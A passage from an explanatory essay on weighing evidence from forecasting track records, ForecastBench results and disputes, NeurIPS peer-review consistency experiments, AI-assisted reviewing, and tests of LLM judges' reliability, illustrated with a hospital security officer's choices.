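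A forecaster can avoid the problem by recording each forecast before the outcome is known. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a public test of AI forecasters that accepts forecasts only on unresolved questions. Developers can still backtest on its old rounds. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) relies on such a backtest for its claim that its system is indistinguishable from superforecasters, so readers also have to trust the developers' precautions against leakage.

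### What the record leaves out

Deleting a few bad forecasts can change a score more than a real difference in skill would. Suppose the company made 200 forecasts with an average score of 0.20, and 20 of them were confident but wrong and scored 0.64 each. Without those 20, the average falls to (40 − 12.8)/180, or about 0.15.

Foresight Arena uses a cryptographic commitment to prevent agents from editing their forecasts later. Each agent publishes a short code computed from its forecasts, which reveals nothing about them, and discloses the forecasts after the deadline. Anyone can then recompute the code and check that the forecasts haven't changed. But anyone can register, so a developer could enter 20 agents and advertise the best. If the 20 were equally good, each answered 100 questions, and their luck was independent, then with the standard error of 0.015 calculated above, the best would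 look about 0.03 better than it really was.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a startup founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If every bet were fairly priced, the chance of doing this would be at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, however the trader sized the bets. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for one trader chosen in advance, but a much better one if tens of thousands of traders tried and only the most successful told their stories at a conference. Profits also depend on the timing and size of bets, so they measure forecasting less directly than a Brier score does.

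### Baselines and similar questions

If only 5 per cent of the events in a record happened, someone who said 5 per cent every time would score 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A seller who scored 0.06 on those questions would look impressive next to the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent, but would have done worse than someone who always said 5 per cent.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six models with this kind of baseline on up to about 1,500 Polymarket questions each. The models were given only the question and could not search for news. Always giving the overall share of yes answers scored 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025 and early 2026 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the small model Qwen 7B scored 0.234, which is better than always answering 50% but worse than the baseline. The baseline had a slight advantage because Li and colleagues calculated the share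 from the outcomes of the same questions.

The same models' scores varied much more by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, though there were only 34 geopolitical questions and some subjects are easier to predict. The officer therefore has to choose a reference class here too. For the infusion pumps, 60 past forecasts about software deadlines would probably be more useful than 1,000 about elections.

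Accuracy can also depend on the form of the question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year, but AI did solve one.

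### Reputation in place of a record

Many experts have no scored forecasts, and people judge them by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well this works at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to answer questions about the workshop's subject, in some cases after introductions of about a minute. Each then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew.

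The participants largely agreed on who the best experts were. Their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and people with more years of experience generally got higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the first round of answers, the correlation between rating and accuracy ranged from 0.39 in one workshop to −0.22 in another, where the higher-rated experts did slightly worse. None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant, before or after the participants discussed their answers.

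Workshops of 13 to 25 people are too small to show a modest relationship clearly. Pooling the six first-round correlations gives about 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.37. So reputation may help predict accuracy, but a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing experts is the only way to identify the accurate ones. Reputation may be a better guide in fields such as weather forecasting, where experts soon find out whether they were right.

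### The ForecastBench dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, and 250 "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets. For market questions, entrants normally see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

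In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

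FRI tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41 per cent of the time. This is no reason to think they differ, but it does not show they are equal, because a small sample can give a high p-value even when they do differ. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. FRI wrote that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority, and that the results relied on human forecasts from 2024.

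Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized that human baseline. The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although research suggests that teams do better. Good Judgment also objected that FRI had not addressed the copying of market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest rate decisions. By the system's own account, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

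Good Judgment sells the service that AI threatens to replace, so readers should discount its opinion of how good superforecasters are. But the age of the baseline is a fact, which FRI had already acknowledged. Some of Good Judgment's other evidence is weak. For example, it praises superforecasters for giving a 100 per cent chance to an interest rate cut in September 2025 when the market gave a little over 90, but that is a Brier score advantage of less than 0.01 on a single question.

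The age of the human forecasts also complicates the scoring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the original superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common. ForecastBench adjusts for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, so the adjusted score measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than the market.

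In August, Dominus (2026) used this in *The Copier Line* to test whether anyone had beaten the market. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction is necessary because the 95 per cent interval for a forecaster with no advantage will fall wholly on the winning side 2.5 per cent of the time. Dominus estimated that about 90 entries might have been as good as the market. Chance would then make about two of them look better, and two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. For a single entry among the 527 to pass, its p-value would have to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters'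 was 0.017.

Dominus argues that these two p-values still deserve attention without the correction, because other people had named both forecasters before the analysis. The argument is good in the case of the superforecasters, whom FRI included from the start as a standard of comparison. It is weaker in the case of Cassi, because FRI had singled out Cassi's system for its high score on the same leaderboard.

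Dominus says the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but they were scored against the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and slightly more accurate. This makes entrants look somewhat worse than a comparison with the older price would. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (75 per cent) did no better than someone who copied the older price.

The three findings are compatible because they concern different questions. The table gives the adjusted scores on market questions. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

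| | Adjusted score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | |

Cassi's system is ahead of the superforecasters by about 0.005. If the two errors are independent, the interval around that lead is about plus or minus 0.024, so the data do not show which is better. Both may be slightly better than the market, while most other entries are clearly worse. An entry that trails the market can still match the superforecasters overall if it does well on dataset questions, where FRI counted 17 submissions ahead of them in July. Good Judgment's objection does not change these numbers, but it limits what they show about superforecasters who work in teams today.

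A reader who follows the published scores over time could also mistake a change in question difficulty for a change in a forecaster's accuracy. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score), where the score is the adjusted score plus the average difficulty of the questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported an index of 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' index was 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The average difficulty had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077, so the same adjusted score of −0.0173 now gave 100 × (1 − √0.0597), or about 75.6.

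FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The best recent substitute is a live contest on Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale (p = 0.935), down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. This comparison avoids Good Judgment's main objection because it used current human forecasts, and it also found no clear difference between the best AI systems and very good human forecasters.

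### Short records and distant claims

People often cite accurate forecasters on questions that will not resolve for decades. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, gives some evidence on whether a good short-term record justifies this. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity's future, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that the superforecasters' records covered only short periods.

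The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve out of the tournament's 172. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

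The participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100, so giving extra weight to the more accurate forecasters would not favour higher or lower estimates. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions, since nobody yet knows whose long-term estimates are right. Thirty-eight questions are also a small sample.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting contests suit such questions badly because forecasters learn slowly whether they were right, and short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Small probabilities make this worse. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of a series of disasters, another gives 0.1 per cent, and the first is right. By the formula used above, an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart would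 take about 3,000 resolved questions. A record on elections and interest rates may contain thousands of questions but almost none on which those two forecasters would disagree. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead.

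## What happens when peer review is run twice

Conference organisers can measure how repeatable their decisions are by sending the same papers to two committees and counting how often the verdicts match. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021. Nobody can score the decisions the way they score forecasts, because no later event settles whether a paper deserved its place.

### Two committees and 882 papers

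Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the 2021 experiment as program chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They chose a tenth of the submissions at random, gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random between two copies of the paper. A different senior area chair oversaw each copy. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and had to answer both sets of reviews. The results cover the 882 papers still under review when authors received the first reviews.

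| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent. Together they accepted papers 401 times, and in 203 of those cases (50.6 per cent) the other committee rejected the paper. Rejections were more repeatable, since when one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9 per cent of the time.

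The 23 per cent looks better than it is, because two committees that never opened the papers would also agree on most of them. If each accepted 22.7 per cent at random, which was the average rate in the experiment, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement two judges cover:

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance = 1 − 23.0/35.1 = 0.34

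Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The two committees had a kappa of about one third.

Even a kappa of 0.34 may be slightly too high, because it counts 118 papers as agreements that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews and before either committee had decided. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6 per cent and kappa falls to 0.31.

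The 2014 experiment had much the same result. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent, with a kappa of 0.33. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other, though with so few papers the share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 62 per cent. The figures show no sign that reviewing became noisier between the two experiments, although submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold and many researchers believed that this growth had made it noisier.

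After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed the chairs of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline. In 45 per cent the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7 per cent the chair thought the other committee was right. But on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts, so borderline papers do not explain all the disagreement. One committee also flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but they had only three papers in common.

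### Why a stricter conference is more arbitrary

Area chairs had marked which of their decisions could move up or down a level, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could estimate what would have happened with a higher or lower bar.

| Papers accepted | Average acceptance rate | Share of accepted papers the other committee would reject | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks and spotlights | 3.1% | 89% | 0.08 |
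| All but the acceptances marked as movable | 16.0% | 63% | 0.25 |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 0.34 |
| Also the rejections marked as movable | 34.4% | 43% | 0.35 |

Part of the rise in the third column is unavoidable, because a stricter committee is less likely to accept any given paper. Kappa corrects for this and still falls. One reason is that a shorter list has more near misses per place. Suppose the quality of 1,000 papers follows a bell curve, and call a paper a near miss if it is within 0.3 standard deviations below the bar. A conference that takes the best 250 has about 104 near misses, or 0.4 per place. A conference that takes the best 30 has about 27, or 0.9 per place. Small differences of opinion can swap a near miss for an accepted paper, so they change a larger share of the shorter list.

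Lawrence's *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* gives the base rate as another reason. Suppose a committee wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the papers that fall short. If 250 of 1,000 papers deserve a place, it wrongly accepts 75. If only 50 deserve one, it wrongly accepts 95, almost twice the number of deserving papers. Lawrence adds that there is no natural boundary between acceptable and unacceptable papers, and that the bar often falls at the level of quality where papers are most concentrated.

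The drop at the very top also occurs because chairs choose talks and spotlights partly for their interest to a broad audience, and judging that depends more on taste than scoring a paper does. When one committee picked a paper for a talk or spotlight, the other accepted it in some form 52 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary acceptances. The other committee did accept all six papers picked for talks, but six is too few to show much. A reader should probably give these labels little extra weight.

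### How much of a score is the reviewer's own

For the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Of the variance in scores, 1.28 came from judgments that reviewers shared, 0.24 from differences in leniency, and 1.27 from opinions that other reviewers did not share. After a correction for leniency, unshared opinion therefore made up about half of the remaining variance. Two reviewers' corrected scores for the same paper should then have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50.

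Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel some of the private opinion and raise the correlation between committees to 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The measured correlation between the two committees' averages was only 0.55. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. More likely, reviewers of the same copy read one another's comments and their scores moved closer together, so some of what looks like shared quality was agreement within one committee.

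Studies of grant review have found similar results. In a 2017 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recruited experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had four panels score the same applications. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart. In a 2012 study, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels review the same 65 medical proposals. Agreement between the panels had a kappa of 0.23, both for the scores each panel agreed on and for the averages of the scores its members gave before they met. So agreement within a panel after discussion is weak evidence that a different panel would agree.

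Journals usually rely on two or three reviewers who never meet. A 2010 meta-analysis by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering more than 19,000 manuscripts, and found an average kappa of 0.17. That is lower than the NeurIPS figure partly because it compares individual reviewers, while a conference decision combines several reviews.

### Whether the verdicts track quality

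Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, but both would be choosing badly. To see whether the 2014 scores measured anything useful, Cortes and Lawrence counted each paper's citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

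The two correlations are weaker evidence than they seem for Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when the scores cover a narrow range. Suppose scores and citations followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, and the conference accepted the quarter with the highest scores. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The measured correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers may be only slightly worse, or no worse, at ranking good papers than bad ones.

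Studies of grant review have found the same difficulty. Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with the work they funded. In 2015 they reported that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations. A year later, Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the grants with scores in the best fifth and found that, within that group, scores predicted productivity poorly. Together, the results suggest that review scores carry some information across a wide range of proposals but very little among those near the top, where most funding decisions fall.

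Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations don't reflect a paper's use in industry or public policy. Papers in fashionable fields are cited more, and researchers sometimes cite a paper to correct it. The reviewers were also not trying to predict citations. The form had a separate question about likely impact, and answers to it correlated somewhat more strongly with citations, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later attracts readers.

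Another reply is that some disagreement is legitimate. A reviewer who cares most about rigour and one who cares most about originality can read a paper equally well and score it differently. In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, although they presumably understood the work. If there is no single right ranking, a perfectly consistent committee would apply the same preferences every time, and a certain kind of paper would never get in. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against removing subjectivity altogether. They suggest that reviewers score qualities like rigour and originality separately and that the program committee decide openly how to weigh them.

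Differences in values may justify some disagreements between committees, but they don't justify missing errors of fact. For some of the papers disputed in 2021, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed.

### Letting reviewers use AI

Many reviewers now work with an LLM, so a committee's verdict may partly be a model's. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) compares two policies whose effects the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested in 2026. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using LLMs. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among the papers whose authors had agreed to either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the conservative one.

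| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. On 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.07 either way.

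These results are about the policies, which many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 participants, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy said they had used one in a way it forbade. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed as human-written 48 per cent of the sampled reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban and 35 per cent of those from people assigned to the permissive policy. Detectors make mistakes and survey volunteers may not be typical, so the true rates are uncertain.

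The effect of an LLM on a review could therefore be much larger than the effect of the policy. If the policy changed how only 13 in 100 reviews were written, as the detector's figures suggest, an interval of 0.07 points per review becomes 0.07/0.13, or about half a point, per review changed. If LLM use rose from 22.5 to 91.5 per cent, as the survey found, the interval becomes 0.07/0.69, or about 0.1 points.

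Many verdicts can also change while the average stays the same. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees accepted 23.4 and 22.1 per cent of the papers but disagreed on 203 of them. The ICML trial gives good evidence that allowing limited LLM use did not make the conference more lenient or stricter, but it did not measure whether reviewers noticed more errors.

### Reviews written by AI

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used at its 2026 conference. The system wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. It examined each paper in five stages, including one for correctness and one for significance, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews were clearly labelled, gave no score or recommendation,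 and supplemented the human reviews.

The organisers invited authors, reviewers and chairs to rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 54 per cent considered the AI reviews useful and 20 per cent did not. Fourteen per cent of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

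The survey measures what people thought of the reviews, and nobody checked whether the errors reported in them were real. A reviewer who raises more objections will tend to find more real faults and more imaginary ones, and the ratings fit that pattern. The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI, so enthusiasts and opponents may both have had a disproportionate influence on the results.

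A separate test came closer to measuring correctness. Biswas and colleagues had an LLM insert a single fault into each of 783 copies of published papers, then used another LLM to decide whether each review had caught it. The full system caught 64 per cent of the faults, and a single prompt to the same kind of model caught 43 per cent. These figures estimate sensitivity. The test did not estimate specificity, so a system that flagged every line would have scored 100 per cent. Human reviewers can also miss inserted faults. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found a deliberately inserted flaw.

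Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI systems should not yet produce reviews. Their main evidence comes from ICLR, another machine learning conference, where a detector labelled 21 per cent of 75,800 reviews in 2026 as fully AI-generated. These reviews resembled one another more than the others did, even across different papers. In a simulation, AI reviewers asked stock questions about papers on unrelated subjects. A second reviewer is useful largely because they may notice something the first one missed, so near-identical reviews add little. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers tended to score a paper higher after an LLM had rewritten it, even though the rewrite added no new experiments.

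They answer the objection that human reviewers are inconsistent too by arguing that human errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors. This is a good reason not to replace a whole panel with copies of a model, but a much weaker reason not to add one AI review to several human ones, as AAAI did.

Their comparison of scores is less convincing. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 per cent of the time. But most of those papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores varies less by chance than a single score. The area chairs had also seen the human scores when they made their decisions, so the test partly measures how closely the chairs followed their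 reviewers.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026), a paper by the maker of a commercial reviewing tool, reports a higher figure for a score that played no part in the conference's decisions. In a sample of 300 ICLR papers, the tool ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82 per cent of the time. The conference had rejected 90 per cent of the papers in the tool's lowest band, compared with half of the whole sample. The sample contained an unusually large share of papers chosen for talks, which probably made the task easier. A one-paragraph prompt to the same model did nearly as well as the full tool, so a buyer would be paying mainly for steadier scores and a more detailed review.

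Noise in human decisions limits what any such figure can show. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.59 between the two NeurIPS committees' final scores implies that a second committee's average would favour the paper the first had accepted only about 79 per cent of the time. An 82 per cent success rate at predicting human decisions may therefore be as good as a human committee's, but neither rate shows whether the judgments are correct.

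Baumann and colleagues ask for trials before conferences automate anything, and some are under way. For 2026, NeurIPS set up an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work without an LLM, use one freely, or use a structured assistant. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from.

### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

A research proposal is harder to judge than a finished paper because there are no results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers reported strong confidence.

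Baig and colleagues found that the models chose the researchers' favourite between about 41 and 60 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60 per cent, while other researchers would do so an estimated 77 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents' ability to carry out tasks.

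The researchers' 77 per cent should also be interpreted cautiously, because it applies to pairs selected for clear and confident preferences. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion.

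Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt. The contrast with TASTE could mean that models are poor at judging ideas in advance, or that ten-minute preferences are a poor guide to which ideas would work. Telling these explanations apart would require carrying out some of the proposals.

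### What "accepted" and "peer reviewed" are worth

Based on the 2021 figures, a second NeurIPS committee would accept about 49 per cent of the papers that a first committee accepted and about 15 per cent of those it rejected. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that another committee would accept the paper by 0.494/0.149, or 3.3. That factor is close to the one for a pass from the hospital's LLM judge, but the judge's error rates came from flaws an engineer had tested, while the standard here is only a second opinion.

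A rejection multiplies the same odds by about 0.6, so it is weak evidence against a paper, especially when it comes from a selective venue that turns away good work for lack of space. At least 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues, many of them highly regarded. Very low scores from every reviewer are stronger evidence against a paper than the rejection alone.

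"Peer reviewed" means less than "accepted by" a named venue, because authors can resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere. If the paper had a 15 per cent chance at each of four further conferences, its chance of getting into at least one would be 1 − 0.85⁴ = 48 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, since a paper that keeps being rejected is likely to be weaker, but revising it between attempts raises its chances.

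Readers also can't tell from the phrase what the reviewers checked. ICML expects reviewers to read a paper's body but not necessarily its appendices, where authors often put their proofs. Suppose the hospital's security officer finds an accepted paper reporting that the chip in the infusion pumps can run the new encryption fast enough. If the venue publishes its reviews, the officer can look for a reviewer who questioned the timing measurements or ran the code. If no reviewer mentions the measurements, the officer should treat them as unchecked.

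## Testing a process when the right answers are unknown

NeurIPS had to recruit a second committee to measure how repeatable its decisions were. Programs are much easier to test, because anyone who can use one can choose its inputs and compare the outputs. Suppose the hospital's security officer gets a new LLM judge for the scanner's reports, and the engineer has no time to label any. The officer can still test the judge by rerunning it on the same reports, changing details that should not matter, asking questions whose answers are logically linked, and planting reports whose answers only the officer knows.

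### Running it again

The officer runs the judge twice on 200 reports, and the verdicts differ on 24 of them. A report either describes a real flaw or doesn't, so one of the two verdicts on each of those 24 must be wrong. So at least 24 of the 400 verdicts, or 6 per cent, are wrong. In general, if two runs differ on a share d of yes-or-no cases, their average error rate is at least d/2. It could be far higher, because the judge may make the same mistake in both runs.

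Some repeatability is also artificial. LLMs choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier findings that judges repeat their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1. A seller can therefore make a judge more repeatable by lowering the temperature. Some services also store replies, so a second identical request may return the first reply without running the model again.

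Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges at temperature 0, with response caching disabled. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, but it was also the most influenced by the order of the answers it compared. On JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its kappa with those answers was only 0.29.

### Changing what should not matter

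Swapping the order of two answers should not change which one a judge prefers. If it does, one of the two verdicts is wrong. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32 per cent of its verdicts, so across both orders at least 16 per cent had to be wrong. According to LLMBar's labels, it was wrong 54 per cent of the time. MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts.

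A user can ask for every verdict in both orders and send any that change to a person. This catches inconsistent verdicts but not ones that are wrong in both orders.

Tests of whether length affects a judge's verdict give different results depending on whether researchers compare answers of naturally different lengths or pad them. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict. Yang and colleagues added the same irrelevant text to answers and measured a bias of 0.55 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Padding is the better test of whether length alone matters, because a naturally longer answer may also contain more information.

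*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program from the research organisation RAND that automates such tests. One LLM rewrites the test items, another checks the rewrites, and a person can correct the rewrites. The table shows how often, on average, four LLM judges gave the expected score. The judges give yes-or-no verdicts on safety for FORTRESS and HarmBench, and essay marks from 1 to 6 for PERSUADE.

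| | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrased | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Made longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. This holds for two of the benchmarks but not for FORTRESS. The first row shows that the judges gave the expected mark to only 38 per cent of unchanged PERSUADE essays, so a similar figure after a layout change is no evidence that layout affected them. With about ten items per benchmark, chance could explain many of the differences. The program is probably more useful to the officer than these first results, because it can run the same tests on the hospital's own reports.

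A failed test of this kind proves an error only if the change was irrelevant. A paraphrase that drops the word "probably", for example, may deserve a different verdict. A pass can be very weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because a judge that approves every report will give the same verdict however the order, wording or length changes.

### When someone replaces the judge

The supplier may also change the model behind the judge. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. After a correction for the number of tests, only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a significant difference, and both were improvements from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No judge was best on all four benchmarks, and on one of them, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9 per cent and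 the smallest 77.9.

The software around the model can also affect the results. In another experiment, pairs of LLM judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But the software had counted unreadable first replies as votes for the first answer, and nobody had recorded how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to the debate.

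The officer can keep a fixed set of old reports and run the judge on them again after every update. If many verdicts change, the judge's old error rates no longer apply, though the changes alone don't show whether the new judge is better. If few change, the judge may still be making the same mistakes.

### Asking linked questions

Probabilities have to obey rules, so a forecaster's answers can contradict each other before anyone knows what will happen. Suppose the officer asks the forecasting company, in three separate questions, how likely the pump maker is to first deliver the new encryption in 2027, in 2028, and in either of those years. The company answers 30, 25 and 70 per cent. The third answer should equal the sum of the first two, but that sum is only 55 per cent.

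A bettor could exploit this if the company traded at its own probabilities. The bettor pays 55p in total for two tickets, one that pays £1 if delivery comes in 2027 and another that pays £1 if it comes in 2028. The bettor then sells the company a ticket on "either year" for 70p, and is 15p ahead.

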